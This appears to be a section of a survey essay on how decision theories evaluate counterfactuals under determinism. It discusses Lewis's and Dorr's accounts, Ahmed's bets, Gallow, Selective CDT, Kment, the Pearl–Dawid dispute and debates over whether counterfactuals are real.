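If a choice was already determined, David Lewis's account holds the past fixed until shortly before the choice and allows a violation of the laws. On this account, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives the example of Richard Nixon, who has not pressed the button on his washing machine. The most similar worlds in which he does press it match ours exactly until shortly before he acts. Then a neuron fires that didn't fire in our world, and he presses the button. Everything follows our laws from then on, and his clothes are ready an hour later. Lewis called an event like the neuron's firing a small miracle, meaning only that it violates the laws of our world.

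Cian Dorr defended the rival answer in 2016. He argued that if Nixon had pressed the button, no law of nature would have failed, but the past would have been different all the way back to the beginning of the universe. The differences could be microscopic for nearly all of that time.

A counterfactual that changes the past in this way "backtracks", and some ordinary counterfactuals clearly do. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) gives the example of someone on a high roof who says that if she were to jump, there would be a safety net, because she doesn't want to die. Theorists dispute whether the counterfactuals that guide choices should backtrack too.

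For nearly every decision, what we hold fixed makes no difference to what the agent gets. Nixon's clothes are clean on both Lewis's account and Dorr's, and he doesn't care about one neuron or the early positions of some particles. The difference usually doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem either. Yesterday's prediction stays the same on Lewis's account, and on Dorr's the changes to the past can be too small to affect it, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. The difference matters only if the predictor relied on exactly the details that would have been different.

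### Betting on the causes of one's own choice

Ahmed devised a bet whose payoff depends on these details. Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is still free to choose. She can raise her hand, which commits her to Bet 1, or lower it, which commits her to Bet 2. Both bets are on P, the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

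| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower) | +$1 | −$10 |

If Suzie raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this before she chooses, so Ahmed thinks she should obviously lower her hand.

A CDT agent that uses Lewis's account raises it. In the most similar worlds in which Suzie chooses differently, that Christmas Day is just as it was, so P is true in all of them or false in all of them. Let p be her confidence in P. Then

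raising is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

lowering is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Raising looks $9 better whatever p is. The argument has the same form as the one for taking both boxes, but it leads Suzie to pick a bet she is certain to lose.

Ahmed's companion case concerns the laws. Kment (2023), in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets it out as a choice between affirming and denying L, a deterministic system of laws. The agent values saying something true at 1 and something false at 0, and is highly confident of L. On Lewis's account, the options usually compare like this:

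| | Value of affirming L | Value of denying L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and the agent affirms it | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and the agent denies it | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, the agent would have needed a miracle to deny L, and that miracle would have made L false and the denial true. In the middle row, the agent would have needed the miracle to affirm L, and the affirmation would have been false. Denying L is therefore never worse than affirming it and is sometimes better. But an agent that is 99% confident of L, and whose choice is no evidence about L, will speak truly 1% of the time by denying L and 99% of the time by affirming it.

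### The cost of changing the past instead

Dorr's account gets both cases right. If Suzie had raised her hand instead of lowering it, the distant past would have been different and P would have been false, so she correctly expects to lose. The laws stay as they are, so the agent that is confident of L affirms it. Schwarz, who discusses these cases in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, thinks Dorr's argument is strong. But if a theory relies on this account, the past depends non-causally on the choice, and Ahmed objects to that.

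An agent that follows Lewis's account also loses money on other bets. Gallow describes an agent that is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens. It can take a safe bet, which pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one, or a long shot, which pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. If it is going to take the safe bet, it thinks the long shot would have paid $11, because choosing the long shot would have required a miracle. If it is going to take the long shot, it thinks the safe bet would have paid nothing. The long shot looks $1 better in either case, so the agent takes it and gets $1 instead of $10.

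A second bet replaces "there is no miracle" with "the universe began in state c", and the agent is certain that it did. Dorr's account gives the right answer in the miracle bet but recommends the long shot here, because it implies that any other choice would have meant a different beginning. Lewis's account recommends the safe bet. Dorr's account therefore costs the agent $9 on the bet about the initial state, which it changes, and Lewis's costs the agent $9 on the miracle bet, because it allows a miracle.

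Kment adds a case in which changing the past leads to a certain loss. The payoffs are the same as Suzie's, but the proposition combines yesterday's actual state of the world with whatever the laws would be. If the laws stay fixed, the proposition has the same truth value whatever she chooses, so raising her hand again looks $9 better but loses her $1.

### Gallow's counterfactuals

Gallow wants to keep two claims: if the agent had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle, and if it had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same way. He derives them from causal models in which changing one variable leaves every variable it doesn't influence unchanged. One correct model contains the agent's choice and whether there is a miracle. Another contains the choice and the initial conditions. Both claims are true because the choice influences neither of the other variables.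 A CDT agent therefore takes the safe bet in both of Gallow's cases. It also affirms L and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Together, the two claims seem contradictory. Gallow avoids this by requiring that the variables in a model be able to take every combination of values. No model can then contain the choice, the miracle and the initial conditions together, because an unbroken law and unchanged initial conditions rule out the other choice. The requirement has an independent purpose, which is to stop a model from treating a die's landing high and its landing odd as facts that one could change separately.

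As a result, the account doesn't settle what to do about a bet on the combined proposition that there is no miracle and the universe began in state c. Gallow thinks it is unclear what the agent should do, because the agent may control the combination even if it controls neither part. He compares this to a coin that someone could toss but doesn't. She can't control whether it fails to land heads, or whether it fails to land tails, but she can make sure it lands neither heads nor tails by not tossing it.

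Schwarz raises eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, and Gallow answers them in the comments. One objection is that an agent could accept one bet that there is no miracle and another on the initial conditions, and then face a single bet that seems equivalent to the pair. It follows from Gallow's account that the agent should accept the separate bets, but nothing follows about the single one. Gallow replies that it can be reasonable to bet that a coin won't land heads, and to bet that it won't land tails, but not to bet on both together if one places the bet by tossing the coin. This reply works for a bet that pays only if both propositions are true, but it is less convincing for a bet that pays separately for each true proposition.

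Another objection is to the account's argument that a choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle. By Lewis's standard of similarity between worlds, a different choice always comes with a miracle, so the choice seems to influence whether there is one. Gallow answers that the actual choice could also have come about in slightly different ways, some of them miraculous, so the choice alone doesn't settle whether there is a miracle. This answer requires counting some worlds as close to ours in which the agent makes the same choice but a miracle occurs. Schwarz sees no independent reason to count them as close, since no world is more similar to ours than ours is.

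Schwarz also constructs a model in which betting that a past event never happened would have made that true. The model fixes the initial conditions and the general form of the laws, but not the value of one constant in them. Gallow concedes that the 2022 version of the theory allows this. He would restore a stricter requirement from an earlier paper, under which a model must also be correct in the worlds the agent supposes. Schwarz finds this requirement strange, because a world with a miracle may well have a different causal structure.

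The account also doesn't seem to rescue Suzie. Gallow says either Lewis's or Dorr's standard of similarity works for the bets he analyses. But on Lewis's standard, Suzie's choice doesn't influence the world of 10 million BC, so P stays fixed, and she raises her hand and loses $1.

### Ignoring outcomes that would break a law

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) attributes CDT's bias against deterministic laws to the usual way of evaluating counterfactuals. It discusses keeping the laws fixed by allowing impossible worlds, or by treating the agent's claim as being about the actual world's laws, even when the agent is supposing a different world. The agent can then affirm L. But if Suzie holds both the laws and the past fixed, P is fixed too, and she still raises her hand.

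Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose a different theory that covers her case. Their example is Simone, who is 99% sure of a proposition H about the past. If she bets on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. Holding H fixed gives the bet an expected value of

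0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90,

although the only thing she can do by betting is lose $10. Sandgren and Williamson accept that she would win the car if she bet and H were true. They think this is irrelevant to her choice, because she would be hoping to break the laws of nature.

Their Selective Causal Decision Theory has three steps:

1. Strike out every combination of an act and a state of the world that the agent is sure would violate the laws.
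2. For each act, rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Choose the act with the highest causal expected utility by those probabilities.

For Simone, betting is now worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. For Suzie, the only remaining outcomes are losing $1 by raising her hand and gaining $1 by lowering it. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the laws allow a mistaken prediction, so the agent excludes no outcomes and takes both boxes.

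Ignoring outcomes because they would violate the laws is different from conditioning on the act, which discounts outcomes because they are unlikely. But the two can be hard to separate. Suppose the agent is certain that a predictor worked out their choice from the past and the laws. A mistaken prediction would then violate the laws. It seems the agent would have to ignore both outcomes in which the predictor is wrong, compare $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking two, and take one box. Sandgren and Williamson hope the theory can recommend two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, but Solomon doubts this in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*.

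Sandgren and Williamson also leave open how sure the agent must be of a violation. If the theory requires certainty, Suzie must take every outcome seriously even when she is 99% sure that the past determines her choice, and she raises her hand. Yet if P matches her choice 99% of the time, she loses an average of 89 cents by raising her hand and gains an average of 89 cents by lowering it. A lower threshold avoids this, but then a tiny change in her confidence near the threshold could reverse the advice.

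### Mixing the two expectations

Kment would have the agent hold fixed everything its decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all of these facts. This amounts to conditioning on the act if the facts determine the choice, and to intervening if they don't. An agent that is unsure whether they do takes a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on how likely it thinks the facts are to determine its choice.

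Suzie is certain of determinism, so she conditions, lowers her hand and wins $1. An agent confident of L affirms it, at least in the ordinary version of that case.

Newcomb's problem is more awkward. With the usual figures, conditioning favours one box by $979,000 and intervening favours two by $1,000. Suppose the agent gives conditioning a weight of w for both options, and the predictor is equally accurate whether or not the choice is determined. One box is then better when

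979,000w > 1,000(1 − w),

which is true if w is above about 0.1%. By this calculation, an agent that takes determinism even slightly seriously should take one box. Kment accepts that the theory disagrees with CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem, and therefore rejects the general principle that an agent should take whichever option does better in every state it can't affect.

Two-boxers can still appeal to the friend who knows what is in the opaque box. Kment agrees that an agent should defer to someone better informed, but thinks the ideal adviser would know every fact that the choice doesn't affect. If determinism is true, such an adviser already knows which option the agent will take, and the other option is incompatible with what the adviser knows. This weakens the appeal to the friend, but it also makes the choice of boxes depend on whether determinism is true, a question in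 physics that seems to have little to do with the boxes.

The proposals recommend the following:

| Proposal | Suzie's bet | L | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with Lewis's miracles | Raise, lose $1 | Deny | Two boxes |
| CDT with Dorr's changed past | Lower, win $1 | Affirm | Usually two boxes |
| CDT with Gallow's counterfactuals | Raise, on Lewis's standard of similarity | Affirm | Two boxes |
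| Selective CDT | Lower, win $1 | Affirm | Two boxes, unless the laws guarantee the prediction |
| Kment's mixture | Lower, win $1 | Affirm | Often one box |

The qualifications in the last column may be unavoidable. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022), Elga considers theories that average an act's value over the worlds in which the agent supposes that it performs the act. He argues that no such theory can give causal theorists the answers they want in both a bet on the laws and a version of Newcomb's problem. Fusco (2023) defends CDT against this argument by treating laws as a kind of predictor, and stresses that an act's value can change as the agent becomes more confident of choosing it.

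### Whether Suzie has a decision to make

Causal theorists can also deny that these bets test their theory. Sobel argued that an agent in such a case can't consistently think that both acts are open to it, so a theory of choice has nothing to recommend. Sandgren and Williamson reply that if determinism is true, the same argument would apply to every decision, because the past and the laws always leave only one act open.

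James Joyce defends a narrower version. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella could divide the possibilities into cases such as "it rains and the laws determine that I take the umbrella", but she doesn't need to. She can consider only whether it rains, which leaves her a real choice. Suzie can't do this because her winnings depend on what determined her act, so Joyce concludes that she is finding out what she will do rather than deciding it.

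Sandgren and Williamson don't see why caring about what determined an act should mean that an agent is only finding out what she will do, not choosing it. Suzie doesn't know which act the past has determined, and she can deliberate about raising her hand just as she would about taking an umbrella. They also describe a bet in which lowering a hand earns $100, while raising it loses $100 if one hypothesis about the past is true and earns $200 if another is. Barbara is nearly certain of the first hypothesis, and Ian is nearly certain of the second. It seems that Barbara should lower her hand and Ian should raise his, but a theory on which neither of them faces a decision can't provide a recommendation for either.

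Joyce's defence has more trouble with a case in which the past rules out only one of three acts.

| | Past rules out act 1 | Past rules out act 2 | Past rules out act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | (100) | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 10 | (0) | 10 |
| Act 3 | 10 | 10 | (0) |

The bracketed figures are for combinations that would break the laws. Whatever the past was like, the agent can still take two of the three acts, so even Joyce should agree that it has a choice. It doesn't know which two, so it can't drop the unavailable act. Without breaking the laws, act 1 can earn only 0, while acts 2 and 3 each earn 10 whenever the agent can take them. Selective CDT permits either act 2 or act 3. Ordinary CDT counts the bracketed 100, so it recommends act 1 to an agent that is confident enough that the past has ruled that act out.

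## Whether there is a correct counterfactual model to find

Lewis and Dorr disagree about whether the laws or the past would have been different if Suzie had chosen differently. If there is a fact about this, at least one of them is wrong. But nobody will ever observe Suzie making the other choice, and some researchers doubt that there is such a fact. If they are right, an agent that loses money may have made no mistake about the world, because its counterfactual model was neither true nor false.

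### Facts about what would happen

Realists think there are facts about what would happen and that a counterfactual model is right or wrong about them. Rational choice seems to need such facts. Pearl (2021) says in *Causation and Decision Theory* that every account of rational behaviour presupposes knowledge of how the world would change if the agent acted differently.

Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, gives one account of what could make counterfactuals true. Suppose Clare meets a friend at a café, and we ask what would have happened if she had failed to arrive. Fernandes rewinds the universe to the latest time at which arriving and failing to arrive were about equally likely, which she calls the branchpoint. With A for the supposition, C for the result and "Prior" for the state of the world up to the branchpoint, the chance of C if A were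 true is

P(C given A and Prior).

Suppose that, as of the branchpoint, 90% of the ways Clare could fail to arrive involve a mishap. Then if she had failed to arrive, there would have been a 90% chance that she had had a mishap, and her friend would probably have got a message about it. These probabilities are objective chances, which come from physics and don't depend on what anyone believes.

Evidence about such chances has to come from similar cases. Someone who has seen other reliable people miss appointments can learn how often a mishap was the cause, but those cases are little use for judging Benedict, who is careless about all his appointments. Fernandes accepts that this reasoning requires different cases to share enough of their probabilistic structure, but no single case can establish that they do.

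Some disagreements remain even if everyone knows the chances. Suppose a man declines to bet on a coin, and it then lands heads. Many philosophers say he would have won if he had bet on heads. Fernandes says he would have had a 50% chance of winning, because the branchpoint came before the toss. No experiment could settle this, because nobody can replay the toss with the bet added. The disagreement also doesn't affect what he should have done, since everyone agrees that the bet had a 50% chance of winning when he had to decide.

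For a realist, a wrong model is a false belief, and the loss from using it is the regret, calculated from the true chances, of the act that ranks highest under it. The loss can be zero, as it was for the traveller whose estimates for both routes were too low by the same amount.

### Pearl and Dawid on the patient who survived

Statisticians disagree about whether some counterfactuals have a definite probability even when a perfect trial has measured the effect of every option. Suppose 60% of patients survive with a treatment and 50% survive without it. Ann took the treatment and survived. What is the chance that she would have died without it?

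Pearl's approach assumes that each patient already has a fixed response to both options. A "response variable" records which response each patient has. As with Sjölander's two populations of smokers, the trial's results fit many different mixtures of responses, including these:

| Patients per 1,000 | Treatment harms nobody | Independent outcomes | Treatment harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
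| Survive only with treatment | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| Survive only without treatment | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Survive either way | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| Die either way | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Chance that Ann would have died without treatment | 17% | 50% | 83% |

In every column, 600 patients survive if everyone takes the treatment and 500 survive if nobody does. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) shows that for some survival rates the last row could be anything from 0 to 100%. On Pearl's view, one mixture is the true one, although we can't identify it from the trial.

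The statistician Philip Dawid argues that there need not be a true mixture. If Ann's response to each option were fixed, someone who measured enough about her could predict without error what would happen to her under either one. Dawid sees no scientific reason to assume this, and he thinks the question about Ann is meaningless if no real property fixes her response.

Beckers offers a compromise, agreeing with Dawid that response variables don't always correspond to anything real and arguing that this can happen even in a deterministic world. In a simplified version of his example, a system has a fundamental state of 1, 2 or 3, and its output equals its state. A scientist's model records only whether the state is 1. When it isn't, whether the output is 2 or 3 seems random. The scientist could try to remove this randomness by adding a variable that distinguishes state 2 from state 3. But Beckers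 requires that the variables in a model can take every combination of values, so the new variable would have to be able to take either value when the state is 1. That would divide state 1 into two real conditions, although it was supposed to be fundamental.

The argument depends heavily on this requirement, which resembles the one Gallow places on causal models. Without it, the scientist could add a variable that varies only when the state is 2 or 3.

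Beckers agrees with Pearl that the question about Ann can still have an answer. If the model already includes every real cause of survival, he treats the outcome she would have had without treatment as independent of her outcome with it. Ann's chance of dying without treatment is then 1 − 0.5 = 50%, as in the middle column. Any other figure would imply a connection between the two outcomes that nothing in reality supports. Beckers notes that Dawid once suggested the same assumption, and that a separate proposal by Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern gives equivalent results.

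Beckers takes an example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which someone plays Russian roulette with one of two revolvers. Independence is plausible there because you can't learn anything about one cylinder by spinning the other. It is less plausible for Ann, because an unrecorded gene might affect who benefits from the treatment. If so, the model is incomplete and 50% may be the wrong answer. Beckers accepts that his account is useful only where someone can establish that a model is complete, and gives computer programs as an example.

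An agent that only wants as many patients as possible to survive doesn't need to choose between the columns. It compares 60% survival with treatment to 50% without, and treats everyone. But suppose a hospital counts a death caused by the treatment as twice as bad as a death the treatment could have prevented. It scores the treatment by the number of patients it saves minus twice the number it kills. Per 1,000 patients, the score is +100 in the first column, −100 in the second and −300 in the third. The hospital therefore gives the treatment if it accepts the first column and withholds it if it accepts either of the others, in which case 100 more patients per 1,000 die.

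*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that policies based on counterfactual outcomes usually lead to more deaths than policies based on the effects of interventions. Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's use of that approach to choose whom to treat "utterly meaningless".

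A defender can reply that the hospital has chosen to care about more than the number of deaths. By that standard, withholding the treatment is a mistake if the first column is true and correct if the second is. If Dawid is right and no column is true, the hospital gives up 100 lives to avoid something that isn't real.

### Defining counterfactuals by what they are for

Philosophers often defend a method of evaluating counterfactuals by showing that it matches intuitive judgements. Fernandes objects that a theorist can design a method to produce those judgements without explaining why anyone should care about the results. She thinks we should first identify what counterfactuals are for.

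If their purpose is to guide choice, perhaps we can define them by their role in rational preference. The definition could work as follows for an agent who values money in proportion to its amount:

1. Take an act a and a possible state of the world s. Offer the agent an extra $1 if s obtains, on condition that she takes a.
2. Find out how much this offer raises the value she places on a. If it raises the value by 30 cents, define her probability that s would obtain if she took a as 30%.
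3. Repeat this for every state. An extra $1 in every state is simply an extra $1, so the probabilities for each act must add up to 1.
4. Multiply the utility of a in each state by its probability and add up the results. The total is the value she places on a.

Writing w(s, a) for the probability from step 2, her preferences therefore satisfy

V(a) = Σ_s w(s, a) · U(a, s).

An observer can use this definition to work out an agent's counterfactual model from her preferences. In Newcomb's problem, someone who conditions on her act would pay up to 99 cents to get an extra $1 if she takes one box and finds it full. Someone who intervenes on her act, and thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, would pay up to 50 cents. Both have consistent preferences, so the definition gives each the counterfactuals she already uses.

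By this definition, a one-boxer who expects $990,000 and a two-boxer who expects $11,000 can each have the right model for her own preferences. To rule out one of the two models, we would have to know which preferences are rational, which the two theories disagree about. The definition also doesn't help someone program an agent, because a new program has no preferences among its acts until it has some way of estimating their outcomes.

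Philosophers dispute how causation and counterfactuals are related, so an appeal to causation may not settle which preferences are rational. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, rejects Brian Hedden's claim that a decision theory based on counterfactuals differs from causal decision theory and is better. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, define causation in a way that works with any model of counterfactuals, including ones in which a different choice would mean a different past. If causation can be defined this broadly, we can't choose between those models just by asking what an act causes, because the answer depends on the model.

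### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

Sam Eisenstat and Abram Demski compare counterfactuals to probabilities. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that someone trying to invent probability theory would have gone astray by first looking for the objectively correct beliefs in every situation. It was more useful to allow almost any beliefs, as long as they were consistent with each other. For example, giving both rain and no rain a 60% chance would be inconsistent.

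Similarly, an agent might be free to hold almost any counterfactual beliefs that meet a few coherence conditions. One is that its counterfactual for the act it takes must match what happens. Another, which Demski supports with a Dutch book argument, is that its counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones for any act it might take. Demski at first doubted this approach because nobody could say what the correct logical counterfactuals were, but Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed to.

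The analogy is weaker for learning. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is biased will come to agree after watching enough tosses, provided neither has ruled out the truth. Two agents that disagree about Newcomb's problem may never agree, because the payoffs depend on which act the agent takes, and Demski points out that experiments alone can't separate hypotheses of this kind. A gambler with coherent but badly mistaken beliefs gets evidence of the mistake when he loses money, but in Demski's repeated version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes both boxes gets exactly the $1 it predicted.

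It is also unclear what the coherence conditions are. The proposed conditions for counterfactuals partly determine whether taking two boxes is rational, whereas the axioms of probability don't depend on which bets a person likes. Demski lists other conditions as open questions, including how much of ordinary logic counterfactuals have to obey. If they have to obey too much, an agent that knows its own choice may again be unable to consider the alternatives.

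On the subjective view, an agent can be wrong by being incoherent, and a bookie may be able to win money from it as a result. But coherence doesn't guarantee good results. Whether the two-boxer's poor results count as an error depends on whether rationality requires counterfactual and conditional expectations to match.

Demski compares this view with Jessica Taylor's "counterfactual nonrealism". Demski describes Taylor's position as similar, but says it also includes what Demski calls the inferential theory, on which an agent should evaluate an act by adding the act to what it knows and seeing what follows. Demski thinks nonrealism and the inferential theory come from very different intuitions, and rejects the inferential theory because it leads an agent to refuse to cross Troll Bridge. A nonrealist can still recognise that refusing is a disadvantage without believing in facts about what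 would have happened, because agents that cross actually get 10 while those that stay off the bridge get 0.

### Can counterfactuals justify themselves?

In early 2022, Chris Leong offered $1,000 for the best post about the idea that counterfactuals make sense only to someone who already uses them. Leong's argument starts by rejecting David Lewis's belief that other possible worlds are as real as ours. If they aren't, Leong concludes, counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction. There are then two possibilities:

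- Counterfactuals are built into how people understand the world. People can then study them only from the inside, by using them and describing what they find.
- Counterfactuals are a somewhat arbitrary system that people adopted because it was useful. To justify the system, people have to imagine having adopted a different one, and imagine how each would perform in various circumstances. Both steps use counterfactuals.

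The first step is open to doubt. Fernandes's chances come from the laws of physics and don't require other worlds to be real, so someone can reject Lewis's worlds without accepting that counterfactuals are a human construction.

One commenter thought Pearl's methods had already solved the problem, because an agent can observe some variables, learn how they are related, and calculate what an intervention would do. Leong replied that the variables may already involve counterfactuals. For example, "the number of apples" might mean the number someone would get by counting them, even if nobody does. Taylor made a related point about testing theories. Suppose that according to one theory all swans are white, and according to another a particular lake has black ones. To find a test that separates the theories, a scientist has to consider what she would see under each if she looked in the lake. Leong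 took this as further support for his point.

The prize went to *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, by a writer who posts as tailcalled. In the discussion of the prize, tailcalled argued that people evaluate counterfactuals with brains shaped by evolution, and that different agents' counterfactuals should partly converge because the agents live in the same universe. The laws connecting past and future are the same everywhere, and entropy increases over time, so it is very hard to model the world without using causes. Leong summarised this as the claim that people construct counterfactuals on top of rules that really exist, and was still undecided about it.

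This gives a way out of the circle, because natural selection depends on which animals actually starved and which actually bred. But selection acted mostly on ordinary choices, such as where to look for food, and conditioning and intervening usually give the same answer for those. Convergence on such choices is little evidence that agents would also converge in Newcomb's problem.

Another commenter objected that counterfactuals aren't special, because every attempt to justify knowledge eventually becomes circular. The standard example is induction, or expecting the future to resemble the past. The main evidence for induction is that it has worked so far, but past success justifies relying on it only if induction works. Leong agreed that other concepts, such as probability, might be similarly circular, but thought counterfactuals were unusually fundamental because they appear everywhere.

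If the objection is right, circularity is no reason to stop using counterfactuals, just as it is no reason to stop using induction. But circularity still matters to an agent that wants to check its own model. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer and a two-boxer who each check their model by using it will each approve of the model they already have. A person who uses induction can at least see some of her predictions fail, but the two-boxer expected the opaque box to be empty, so finding it empty gives no evidence against the two-boxer's model.

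### Different counterfactuals for different purposes

There may be no single correct model, because people use counterfactuals for more than one purpose. Fernandes distinguishes between their evidential role, which is to help people infer one fact from another, and their control role, which is to help people bring about what they want. She argues that Lewis-style accounts have problems because they require one relation to fill both roles.

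The two roles conflict over what happens just before the supposed event. For control, the past has to stay fixed because nobody can change it, but for evidence, the event has to come about normally, which usually requires the past to differ in some way. If Clare's friend keeps the past fixed until the last moment, he has to imagine her inexplicably walking past the café door, and he has no reason to expect a message explaining her absence. If he lets the few hours before that differ, he can suppose that she slipped in the bath. Lewis's account lets the past differ only for a short period before the event. According to Fernandes, that period is too short for normal causes but still long enough for some of the past to depend on the choice.

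Fernandes also describes a perfectly reliable fly-swatter, a man who decides to swat whenever, and only when, a fly is in front of him. Suppose a fly arrives and he swats it. His decision was last uncertain before the fly arrived. According to the branchpoint method, if he had decided not to swat, there would have been no fly.

That counterfactual is useful to an observer who sees the man sitting still and wants to know whether there is a fly, but it could mislead the man. Suppose the effort of swatting lowers his utility by 1 and leaving a fly alone lowers it by 5.

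| | Swat | Don't swat |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidential counterfactual predicts | −1 | 0 |
| What happens when there is a fly | −1 | −5 |

If he uses the evidential counterfactual to choose, he sits still and ends up 4 worse off. On this view, a model can be correct for one purpose but lead to worse outcomes when an agent uses it for another.

He can avoid the loss by taking into account that he has already seen the fly. Fernandes's own account of control works in a similar way. An agent controls an outcome if her decision makes the outcome more likely, given the evidence she has while deliberating reasonably. That evidence includes her own beliefs and desires. Fernandes argues that once an agent takes these into account, her decision gives her no further evidence about the past, so she doesn't control the past. This argument is close to the tickle defence of EDT.

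An agent that knows it needs counterfactuals for control may still have to choose how to calculate them. Salamon's *Decision theory* describes three plausible ways to calculate what "would" happen using Pearl's causal diagrams, including the method of timeless decision theory.

Newcomb's problem is hard for pluralists because the agent has only one purpose, to get as much money as possible, and still has to work out what she controls. As with the tickle defence, the answer depends on whether she can observe everything about herself that the predictor used. If she can, then by Fernandes's definition she doesn't control what is in the opaque box, so she should take both boxes. If she can't, the same definition seems to give her control over a prediction the predictor made yesterday, unless Fernandes can show that reasonable deliberation always gives an agent the missing evidence.
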